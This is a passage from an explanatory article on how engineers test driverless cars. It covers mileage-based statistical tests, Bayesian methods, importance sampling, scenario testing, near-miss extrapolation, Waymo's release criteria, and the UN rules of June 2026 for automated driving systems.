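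If engineers set r₁ at a tenth of the human rate, the distance required with no deaths drops to 283 million miles, but each death adds another 235 million. If they set it very close to r₀, the distance becomes too long to drive. Both rates also have to meet the acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal that compared the acceptable rate with a worse one, because that test doesn't reliably reject systems that are worse than acceptable.

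### What engineers believed before the test

A pass at 95% confidence doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the car is safe enough. In an invented example, 100 companies each run the 275-million-mile test. Ten have cars ten times as safe as human drivers, and 90 have cars exactly as safe as human drivers. About seven of the safer cars pass, and so do four or five of the others. More than a third of the cars that pass are therefore no safer than human drivers.

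To calculate the chance that a particular car is safe enough, engineers using Bayesian statistics start with a prior, which states how likely they thought each possible failure rate was before the test. They then update the prior with the test results. But the answer depends on the prior, particularly when there are few or no failures.

Even priors meant to be neutral lead to different mileage requirements. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely requires the familiar 275 million clean miles. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and requires only 176 million. Betschinske and colleagues prefer the first prior until there is an agreed way to include other knowledge.

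Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, propose a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state a limited claim, such as "we are 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers", and the lowest physically plausible failure rate, rather than a full prior. The method then uses the prior least favourable to the car among all those that fit these statements.

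With clean miles, the least favourable prior has just two possibilities. Either the car only just meets the engineers' goal, or it is very slightly worse than the limit. The number of miles needed is:

d = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (r − ε)

Here θ is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal ε, r is the limit and c is the confidence wanted at the end. With a goal 100 times better than the human death rate and c = 95%, the results are:

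| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The first and last figures are Zhao and colleagues' own, and the middle one follows from the formula.

An example with 100 cars shows how 69 million miles can be enough. To match the 90% claim, 90 of the cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers, and the other ten are about as deadly as human drivers. If each car drives 69 million miles, about 89 of the 90 safe cars have no deaths, and so do about 4.7 of the ten deadly ones. Of the cars with no deaths, 95% are therefore safe.

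The driving raised the engineers' confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of the final confidence came from the prior claim. That claim is very strong. Waymo's record shows about 20 times fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark, well short of 100 times. Zhao and colleagues suggest building the prior on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to support a strong enough prior.

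If a single death occurs, the same method requires about 1.6 billion miles under the 90% claim to show that the car is as safe as human drivers, compared with 435 million in the ordinary test. The least favourable prior is now one in which the car is either nearly perfect or slightly worse than a human driver. A nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is slightly worse.

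When the driving record includes a death, the required mileage depends on the lowest death rate that the engineers consider plausible. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death per 10^15 miles. If we set it at one per 10^12 miles instead, the requirement falls from 1.6 billion miles to about 920 million. The method depends much less on guesswork when the record has no deaths.

The difference is even larger when there are many deaths. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that a fleet with 43 deaths has a death rate 20% below the human one. Supporting this claim requires 6.4 billion miles with the even prior and 79 billion with their method. They consider the extra driving reasonable because it avoids hidden optimism. Their method also never supports a claim better than the original goal, however far the cars drive without a death.

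### An older argument from aviation

The basic argument predates robotaxis by decades. Lorenzo Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, recounts its history in a message that Jones quotes. In 1993, Strigini and Bev Littlewood examined claims that software in commercial aircraft contributed to accidents less than once per billion hours. By the failure-free formula, testing such a claim at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

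Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian analysis and found that the limited flying done before certification added almost nothing to the confidence engineers already had. They argued that the other evidence didn't make such claims plausible either. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

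Cars are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because the benchmark set by human drivers is much less strict. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the aviation target. A robotaxi fleet can therefore approach the distance required.

### Old miles and new software

All these formulas assume that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strigini concedes in the message that this is normally false, but defends the assumption as a best case, because a company that can't support its claim when every mile is fully relevant can't do so with less relevant miles.

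The failure rate can vary from road to road, but the test miles need the same mix of conditions as later use. Suppose a car's true rate is 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles in cities and 2 on freeways (invented figures). If it drives 275 million miles in cities, it has a 25% chance of causing no deaths. If half of its later driving is on freeways, its overall rate will be 1.25, which is worse than the human average. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and Auto.cz notes that it covers areas with practically no snow.

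Events also have to be independent. If every fatal crash killed two people, a car at the limit would have half as many fatal crashes, and its chance of driving 275 million miles without a death would be 22% instead of 5%. This effect is small because most fatal crashes kill one person. A bad software release is a more serious source of dependence, because it can cause several deaths across the fleet in the same week.

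Software updates are the hardest problem for a robotaxi company trying to prove a low error rate. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many releases, including the one that sent its cars past stopped school buses. Suppose the company releases new software every six weeks (an invented interval) and only the current version's miles count. At 50 million miles a quarter, each version drives about 23 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that the version is less than about 12 times as deadly as human drivers.

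Templeton points out that throwing away all the miles driven by earlier versions is too strict, since each version is mostly the same as the one before. Templeton also agrees that no fixed version will drive hundreds of millions of miles until fleets are massive. But counting the old miles in full assumes that no update ever makes the car worse.

One compromise is to reduce confidence a little with each update. Suppose engineers believe there is a 95% chance that the current version is safe enough, and a 2% chance that any update makes it unacceptable. Their confidence falls to 93% after one update and 78% after ten, unless new driving or other tests restore some of it. The 2% is invented, and a company would find it hard to justify any particular figure. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can change its behaviour significantly.

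Zhao and colleagues think treating the rate as constant may be a fair first approximation in one case, when simple safety subsystems prevent most of the harm. The car's overall failure rate may then stay about the same while its learned components change. But this isn't guaranteed, because updating the learned components also changes the situations that the safety subsystems have to deal with.

They also extrapolated the trend across updates by fitting several models to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which contained 528 disengagements (failures in which a human driver took over). The models that predicted best gave a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts can help a company plan its testing, but they can't show that the latest version is safe. If the newest update has made the car much worse, the forecasts won't reflect that until the next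 failure.

### Checking that a fix worked

Engineers often need to answer a narrower question, which is whether an update has fixed a particular error. Here it is better to count encounters than miles. If the car makes the error in a share q of encounters, its chance of getting through n encounters without an error is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

Suppose the old software made the error once in 1,000 encounters. About 3,000 encounters without the error show, at 95% confidence, that the new software's rate is lower. The fix may still have achieved little, because a rate of 1 in 1,100 would also count as lower. To show a tenfold improvement, to below 1 in 10,000, the fleet needs about 30,000 encounters without the error.

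The earlier school bus example used invented figures of one violation in 2,000 encounters and 3,000 encounters a week. At those rates, Waymo would need 6,000 encounters without a violation, or two weeks of school days, to show any improvement, and 60,000, or 20 weeks, to show a tenfold improvement. If its two cars passed the buses in the Austin parking lot 100 times (also an invented figure), they would have had a 95% chance of making no mistake even without a fix.

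An encounter counts towards the total only if somebody would have noticed an error. If the fleet meets 30,000 stopped buses but only a third of them have working cameras, and nothing else detects violations, the clean record covers 10,000 encounters and shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 3,300.

The old error rate may be uncertain as well. Suppose engineers know of five violations in 5,000 encounters before the fix. That is 1 in 1,000, but the five could have been bad luck. If the fix changed nothing, each violation was equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined record, before or after the update. The chance that all five came before it is:

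(5,000 / (5,000 + n))^5

This falls to 5% when n is about 4,100, so the engineers need 4,100 clean encounters instead of 3,000 to show that the fix made any difference.

Knowing what triggers the error can reduce the number of encounters that need to be counted. Suppose the bus was partly hidden in 1 encounter out of 50, and the old software failed in 1 out of 20 of those encounters and in no others. Its overall rate would still be one error per 1,000 encounters. Showing that the new software fails in fewer than 1 in 20 encounters with partly hidden buses takes 59 such encounters without an error.

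This saves no time in ordinary driving, because the fleet has to meet about 3,000 buses to find 59 that are partly hidden. It saves a lot if engineers can stage those encounters on a test track or reproduce them in simulation. But 59 error-free encounters with hidden buses wouldn't reveal an error with a different trigger, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

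## Testing rare failures without waiting for them

Engineers can study a rare failure with less driving if they create the dangerous situation on purpose, in a simulator or on a test track. They can also measure a more common event that leads up to the failure, such as a near miss. Both methods replace some of the driving with an assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, more tests won't necessarily reveal it.

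### Plain simulation

The simplest approach is to simulate ordinary traffic many times and count the failures. If a failure has probability p per run, the standard error after n runs, as a share of p, is about:

relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(np)

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a 10% standard error therefore takes about 100 million runs, of which only about 100 end in failure. If each run covers 30 seconds of driving and the simulator works in real time, the runs would take 95 years on one computer or five weeks on 1,000 computers. The developer would have to repeat them for each new version of the software.

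### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then corrects the result. The estimate of the failure probability from N runs is:

p ≈ (1/N) × sum over runs of I(x) × P(x)/q(x)

Here x describes the situation in a run, such as the gap and speed of a car cutting in. I(x) is 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is the probability of that situation in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the run's weight.

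Suppose 1 in 10,000 cut-ins is very tight, and the tested car crashes in 1 in 100 of those and in no others. Its true crash rate is then one in a million cut-ins. If engineers make half of their runs tight, they correct for this by giving each tight run a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are about 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Sampling cut-ins at their natural frequency would take about 100 million runs to reach the same precision, which is 5,000 times as many.

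Sarkar and Czarnecki explain that the ideal test would include only situations that lead to a crash, in their natural proportions. A single run would give the exact crash probability. But engineers would need to know that probability already to calculate the run's weight, so in practice they approximate the ideal test. Sarkar and Czarnecki's approximation simulates drivers who care too little about keeping their distance or too much about getting ahead. For risky cut-ins, it was roughly 10,000 times faster than plain simulation.

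A poor choice of q can make the result badly wrong without any warning. Suppose the car in the example has a second, unknown weakness. Motorcycles make 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary cut-ins, and the car hits 1 in 500 of those motorcycles, which raises its true crash rate from one in a million to three in a million. The 10,000 ordinary runs include only about ten motorcycles, and there is a 98% chance that the car hits none of them. The engineers then report a rate of one in a million, a third of the true figure, with a standard error of only 10%. In the other 2% of cases, one motorcycle crash, with a weight of about 2, raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, more than 30 times too high.

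These errors cancel out on average, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But an engineer who runs the test once will probably get the answer that is too low. If the simulator contains no motorcycles at all, the method is wrong even on average, because q has to be above zero for every situation in which the car could crash.

The same idea could in principle shorten road tests. A test fleet could drive half its miles near schools instead of 1%, and engineers could weight the results to correct for the difference. Betschinske and colleagues found no published example of this. Real routes differ in road layout, weather, traffic and many other ways, and nobody has shown how to calculate the weights. Failures may also be common on a route for a reason the engineers haven't identified, so other routes with the same known features may not produce them.

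### Traffic trained to cause crashes

A cut-in can be described by two or three important numbers, but on a busy road many vehicles make decisions several times a second. The weight of a run is then the product of the probability ratios at every step. If engineers change the behaviour of every vehicle at every step, the weights vary so much that a few runs largely determine the estimate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by having the vehicles around the tested car drive normally except at selected moments, when one of them might make a dangerous move. A neural network learned by trial and error when to introduce these moves and how often, and was rewarded for making the crash estimate more precise.

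Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to learn about crashes because they are so rare, a problem known as the curse of rarity. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments that contain no information about crashes from the training data and joined up the rest. When they trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

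They then counted how many tests it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400-meter trips (simulated) | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25-kilometer trips (simulated) | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout (simulated) | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
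| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

The speed-up is about 900 to 2,400 times in simulation and more than 100,000 times on the tracks, where a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The track figures for ordinary traffic must be calculations, because measuring them would require driving a car round a track 25 million times.

The result in the first row is the most convincing because Feng and colleagues checked it directly. They ran 234 million trips in ordinary simulated traffic, and the car crashed about once per 6 million trips. In the trained traffic it crashed about once per 300 trips, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate agreed with the one from ordinary traffic. The 156 tests on the highway track are less reassuring because they can measure a crash rate that comes from one or two common mistakes but would probably not reveal a weakness like the one with motorcycles.

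One version of Feng and colleagues' test also failed because of poor sampling. They used the network being trained to select the tests it learned from. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate method that stayed the same throughout training.

The test varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but not the weather, so it wouldn't reveal a failure caused by low sun. Its estimates are unbiased only for the simulated traffic and leave out anything real drivers do that simulated drivers never do.

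Researchers have since worked on both the sampling method and its use by outside testers. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) describes how to learn the sampling distribution with a normalizing flow, a network that can generate situations and calculate how probable each one is. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes a two-part independent exam. The first part uses set situations, like a driving test, and the second measures a crash rate in simulated traffic.

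Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this exam to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The system passed on 6 of the 14 skills tested. In the simulated traffic, based on Feng and colleagues' approach, it crashed about once per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The exam also uncovered a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and the developers fixed it.

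Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. A car that crashes every 330 miles also doesn't need an accelerated test, because 33,000 simulated miles in ordinary traffic would produce about 100 crashes. The 2023 comparison is therefore still the better evidence that the method works when crashes are rare.

### Why coverage isn't a failure rate

The first part of that exam is a form of scenario-based testing, in which engineers list the situations a car should handle and test it in each one. They usually start with a description in words, such as "a car cuts in". They then add ranges, such as a gap of 10 to 100 feet and a speed difference of up to 20 mph, and finally choose exact values for each test.

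Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic. They ranked possible cut-ins by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers braked in the recordings. They chose 36 cases, most of them difficult, and ran each one three times. The car failed the skill if it collided in any run.

Choosing the exact values to test gets harder with every added variable, because of the curse of dimensionality. Engineers also have to assume that nothing unusual happens between the chosen values, for example that a car that copes with gaps of 20 and 30 feet also copes with 25. Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that this assumption can fail, and they know of no method that can guarantee it holds.

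A car that passes 99% of its test scenarios may fail rarely or often on the road, depending on how often the scenarios it fails arise. Suppose it fails ten of 1,000 scenarios. If each of the ten arises once per 10 million miles, the car will fail about once per million miles, but if each arises once per 10,000 miles, it will fail about once per 1,000 miles.

To turn the results into a rate, engineers have to add up the scenarios according to how often they occur:

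failures per mile = sum over scenarios of (occurrences per mile) × (chance of failure in that scenario)

In a method by de Gelder and colleagues, which Betschinske and colleagues describe, engineers identify the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimate from driving data how often each one occurs, simulate the car's response and calculate the expected number of failures. But that number leaves out failures in any scenario the engineers didn't identify.

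Coverage figures can make a set of tests seem more complete than it is. The crash types covered by Liu and colleagues' 14 skills made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021. The list therefore includes common kinds of crash, but its 36 cut-ins may not represent all cut-ins, and a driverless car may not crash in the same ways as people do. Betschinske and colleagues found several ways to measure coverage but no accepted threshold for how much is enough.

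### Critical tests of eight autopilots

Random traffic rarely puts a car exactly on the border between stopping and going. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) calculated where that border lies and started their tests there. They tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL.

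For example, suppose a car waiting at a junction has to travel 60 feet to clear it and accelerates at 8 feet per second squared. That takes 3.9 seconds, during which another car travelling at 45 mph covers about 256 feet. If the other car is 500 feet away, the waiting car can easily cross, and if it is 100 feet away, the waiting car clearly has to wait. The most revealing tests place the other car about 256 feet away. Li and colleagues also put a vehicle beyond the junction, so the tested car has to leave room to stop behind it.

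The tests took each car's acceleration and braking into account so that every test had at least one safe solution, and any crash was therefore the autopilot's mistake. The tests revealed major defects in the four autopilots, including crashes, software failures and traffic violations. The crashes happened mainly because an autopilot overestimated what its car could do when it switched from approaching carefully to crossing. Some autopilots were so cautious that they could cause congestion.

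*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the research systems InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. All four had safety problems, which included crashes, traffic violations, unintended route changes and driving off the road.

The results differed significantly from those of the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores autopilots on longer simulated routes. Li and colleagues criticise the Leaderboard for not distinguishing dangers the autopilot could have avoided from those it couldn't. The Leaderboard also missed some hazards that the critical tests found.

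Li and colleagues' tests cover a few kinds of conflict, mainly at junctions and merges, with very few vehicles. They don't claim that the tests represent ordinary driving, so the share of tests an autopilot fails isn't its failure rate in ordinary driving. The results are also weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, because all eight autopilots were publicly downloadable systems.

### What a valid test requires

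Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that a valid test has to avoid two errors. False rejection means failing a car for a crash it couldn't have avoided, such as when another vehicle swerves in a few feet ahead at highway speed. False acceptance means passing a car that didn't have to do anything difficult. For instance, if the car can drive through a green light without changing speed, the test can't distinguish a careful autopilot from one that ignores traffic lights.

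Most tests also depend on two properties of the autopilot, which Li and colleagues call rationality and determinacy. An autopilot is rational if, having passed a hard test, it would also pass easier versions of that test. It has determinacy if, having completed a manoeuvre from one starting point, it would also complete the manoeuvre from any point along the way.

An autopilot without rationality might pass the junction test when the other car is 250 feet away, because it waits. When the other car is 400 feet away, it might start to cross, hesitate halfway and get hit. Engineers could then infer nothing about the easier test from a pass on the harder one. Li and colleagues report that most of the eight autopilots lacked these properties. They conclude that current test methods can't provide strong enough guarantees, and they want developers to design autopilots with both properties.

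This finding weakens the same researchers' earlier method, which simplified testing by assuming that a system that succeeded in the hardest cases would also succeed in easier ones. The failures they found are still valid because each test had a safe solution, but the passes are now much weaker evidence of safety.

Random behaviour causes a similar problem in Liu and colleagues' exam. An autopilot that crashes in 5% of its attempts at a case has an 86% chance of completing all three runs without a crash.

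A long driving record is evidence about a car's crash rate whether or not its autopilot is rational. So is an estimate from importance sampling, which includes easy cases instead of assuming that the car will pass them. The conclusion that strong guarantees are impossible therefore goes too far if it includes statistical tests.

### Learning from near misses

Engineers can also use near misses to estimate a car's crash rate before it has had any crashes. They do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. They choose a measure of danger, fit a curve to its most extreme values, and extend the curve to the point of a crash.

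One such measure is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. Suppose engineers define a near miss as a time to collision below two seconds. A standard formula for the chance that a near miss goes all the way to a crash is:

P(crash | near miss) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here y is the distance from the threshold to a crash, which is two seconds. The scale σ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to a crash, and the shape ξ describes how heavy the tail is. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). With one near miss per 1,000 miles and σ at 0.2 seconds (both invented), the results are:

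| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss becomes a crash | Average distance between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Zero | The car never crashes |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 22 million miles |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million miles |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so 100,000 miles of driving isn't enough to distinguish these three cars. After 10 million miles and 10,000 near misses, the standard error falls to 0.01. If the true value is zero and σ is known exactly, the estimate would then typically be between 14 million and 38 million miles per crash. The method still needs far more than a few thousand miles, but it can require much less driving than a failure-free test, which takes 66 million miles for a rate of one crash per 22 million miles.

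Betschinske and colleagues describe studies in which Åsljung and colleagues applied this method to recordings of ordinary driving. The estimated collision rates were consistent with traffic statistics, and estimating them required much less driving than a failure-free test. However, the estimates depended heavily on which measure of danger the researchers chose.

The method also works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a car that sometimes brakes a little late. But if a car stops smoothly for every pedestrian it detects and fails to detect one in a million, its record will contain few near misses with pedestrians, and the curve can't be used to estimate how often it will hit one at full speed. The method doesn't work for school bus violations either, because a car can pass a stop arm without coming close to anyone.

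### Separating the trigger from the failure

Another method is to measure how often a trigger occurs and how often the system then fails, and multiply the two, as in the first section's chain from trigger to harm. ISO 21448 includes this method. Engineers can measure the two parts in different ways, for example by counting triggers in ordinary driving and measuring the chance of failure on a test track. If they establish each part at 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence.

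The limit in the section on acceptable error rates is one false braking per 600,000 miles, and a failure-free test of it takes 1.8 million miles. Suppose a car wrongly predicts a collision about once per 1,000 miles, but its software then usually decides not to brake. If engineers count 100 false predictions in 100,000 miles, they can be 97.5% confident that the rate is below 1.22 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, the car meets the limit if it brakes for no more than 1 in 730 false predictions. Showing this takes about 2,700 false predictions without any braking.

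If the engineers wait for false predictions to occur on the road, the test takes 2.7 million miles, more than the 1.8 million of the original test. The method reduces driving only if they can get the false predictions elsewhere. Betschinske and colleagues suggest replaying recordings from earlier cars through the new software. If that works, the engineers need only 100,000 miles of new driving.

Before developers can rely on old recordings, they have to show that the recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as new driving would. An older camera might produce false predictions mostly from shadows and a newer one mostly from reflections, and the software might ignore those from shadows more reliably. Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct for such differences.

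### How far to trust the simulator

Engineers can make tests more realistic in stages. *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023) describes testing the software alone in a simulated world, then connecting the car's real computers and sensors to the simulation, then testing on closed courses and finally on public roads. Closed-course tests use real brakes and take place in real weather, but they can't reproduce the variety of public roads.

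In Liu and colleagues' simulated traffic, human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of real crash data from Michigan. The mix of crash types was also similar. The researchers had no real data for checking the simulated traffic's density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

That result supports the traffic model but is weak evidence about whether the tested car behaves the same way in the simulator as on the road. To find out, engineers have to repeat the same encounters in both and compare what the car does.

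Small differences between a simulated car and a real one can matter a lot in dangerous situations. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 22.5 feet per second squared, but the real car brakes at only 20. If both are traveling at 25 mph and take half a second to start braking, the simulated car stops in about 48 feet and the real car in about 52. If a child steps out 50 feet ahead, the simulated car stops almost two feet before reaching the child, and the real one hits the child at about 6 mph. On most trips nobody would notice the difference, but importance sampling concentrates the test on these close calls.

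Engineers can replay real recordings instead of simulating camera images. Betschinske and colleagues say that the industry commonly tests new software this way, and that replay can replace repeated road tests if it has been validated and only the software has changed. A new or repositioned sensor can change what the software receives. The car-parts supplier ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings into what a new sensor would have detected, but Betschinske and colleagues found no public details of how this works.

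### Ten ways to reduce road testing

Betschinske and colleagues (2025) assessed ten ways to reduce the road driving needed for a safety test, including several from earlier sections:

| Approach | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Work back from harm to a limit on hazardous behaviour | Engineers may overlook links between the probabilities |
| Separate the trigger from the failure | The chance of failure may differ between systems |
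| Test redundant channels separately | The channels may fail together |
| Accept lower confidence or smaller safety margins | An unsafe system is more likely to pass |
| Use a sequential test | The guarantee is lost if engineers choose the two rates badly |
| Use Bayesian statistics | The result depends on the prior |
| Drive on harder routes | Nobody has shown how to correct the result |
| Extrapolate from near misses | The result depends on the measure of danger |
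| Convert old recordings for new hardware | No published method shows that the converted data are valid |
| Test a list of scenarios | No list is complete, and there is no agreed threshold for coverage |

They rated each approach on how precisely engineers can calculate the saving, how easily the result could be wrong, how much work remains before anyone can use it, and how much testers need to know about the system's internals. Every approach had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road tests. Only working back from harm and using a sequential test had no rating below neutral.

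Betschinske and colleagues say these ratings are subjective. They consider research on triggers and near misses particularly important, partly because both methods also help engineers understand how a system fails. But the two lead authors had already proposed versions of both, and the supplier Continental funded the assessment, so other experts might rank the ten differently.

Engineers can combine several of these methods, for example by replaying old recordings to measure how often a trigger leads to a failure. Betschinske and colleagues expect scenario tests to become much more important, but they think some road testing will remain necessary because engineers need data from real traffic to check whether their list of scenarios is complete enough.

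## Deciding on release and watching the fleet afterwards

No company can test a driving system completely before releasing it. Deaths are too rare for pre-release testing to measure their rate reliably, no list of scenarios is complete, and every simulator leaves something out. Someone still has to decide whether the cars may drive on public roads, on which ones, and in what numbers. Regulators and several developers now organise that decision around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system's residual risk is acceptable.

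### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this ADS poses no unreasonable risk on these roads". That is too broad to test, so the writers break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports a narrow claim, and why the narrow claims together support the broad one. Here is a short example for one hazard, driving past a stopped school bus:

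| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ADS illegally passes a stopped school bus in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters |
| Argument | It can do so only if it fails to recognise the stopped bus, recognises the bus but goes anyway, or gets wrong advice from a remote assistant. The three chances add up to less than the limit |
| Evidence | Replayed recordings of stopped buses, simulated encounters, and an audit of the assistants' answers |

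Suppose the car requests advice in 1 of 1,000 encounters, and the audit finds that 1 in 100 answers is wrong (both figures are invented). Wrong advice alone then causes a violation in 1 of 100,000 encounters, which uses up the whole limit. The company could require two assistants to agree before the car moves. If the second repeats the first one's mistake 1 time in 10, perhaps because both see the same blurred image, the rate of violations from wrong advice falls to 1 in 1,000,000 encounters.

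The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that there are only three ways to pass a bus. If there is a fourth, the conclusion can be false even if all the evidence is sound. Evidence can also go out of date. Simulated encounters from before Waymo's August 2025 release would not have revealed that the release's new predictions made cars drive around buses.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo tries to find such gaps. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks the case for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. Unusually, the safety case is mainly an argument that Waymo's method for judging releases is sound. Waymo then applies that method to each release.

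### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company applies the method's twelve criteria before safety-relevant software updates, expansions into new areas and the introduction of new vehicles. The first six in this table concern how the car drives, the next five concern hazards and defects, and the last concerns the fleet in service.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Kind of measure |
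|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Mostly numerical |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver | Numerical |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and violations per mile or success per encounter | Mostly numerical |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Numerical |
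| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Mostly judgement |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of situations that could badly injure someone, and performance in them | Mixed |
| System safety | Hazards from faults, functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Mixed |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Mixed |
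| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement | Pass or fail, then judgement |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug | Mixed |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and deadlines for closing them | Mixed |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service | Mostly judgement |

The labels in the last column follow from Favarò and colleagues' descriptions of the criteria, but are not their own. They publish no thresholds. They think industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks only after settling which measures to use. Until then, outsiders can see what Waymo measures but can't check whether a particular release passed.

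The criteria cover more than crash rates, so in principle they can catch errors that don't cause a crash. A target for success per encounter is the right kind of limit for school buses, but Waymo sets such targets only for "prioritized" behaviours, which Favarò and colleagues don't list. The criterion on impeded progress covers cars that block traffic, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout. However, a target for the average rate of stops may not limit the disruption when hundreds of cars stop at once.

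Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up such different risks into one number. The company instead weighs the criteria together, and failing one seldom decides whether it deploys. However, a single event can block or restrict a deployment, and this has happened in the past.

Even a safe release could easily fail one of twelve tests by bad luck, so judgement has an advantage over a rule that every release must pass them all. But judgement also makes it easier to excuse a real failure when a launch date is close. Waymo guards against this mainly by setting or reconfirming the targets before each evaluation.

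Each method has an expert who recommends targets and reports the results. A steering committee of senior managers drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release.

The board can also limit a release instead of rejecting it. It can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, cap the fleet's mileage, allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain, or give the new software to a few cars first. Suppose a release has a fault that appears on average once per 500,000 miles. If a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week switches over at once, the fault will appear about four times in the first week. If only 5% of the cars switch, they will drive 100,000 miles that week, with an 18% chance that the fault appears. The gradual rollout limits the harm from this fault but probably won't reveal it within a week. A fault that appears once per 10,000 miles would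 appear about ten times in the same cars that week.

Favarò and colleagues admit that meeting the twelve criteria isn't enough to show a system is safe. The criteria depend on good tools, data and safety management, which another company might lack, and some criteria are more mature than others. Waymo also judges a new release partly on data from older ones that it considers similar enough. Using older data is unavoidable when no version drives far before the next one replaces it, but it relies on the company knowing what an update has changed.

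### The UN rules of June 2026

On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, adopted two parallel sets of rules for ADSs. One is UN Regulation No. 185. The other is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two because they belong to separate treaties with different members, as Inside Global Tech (2026) explains:

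| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU countries, Japan, South Korea | US, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country may adopt, change or leave |
| Takes effect | Around January 30, 2027 | When a country puts it into its own law |

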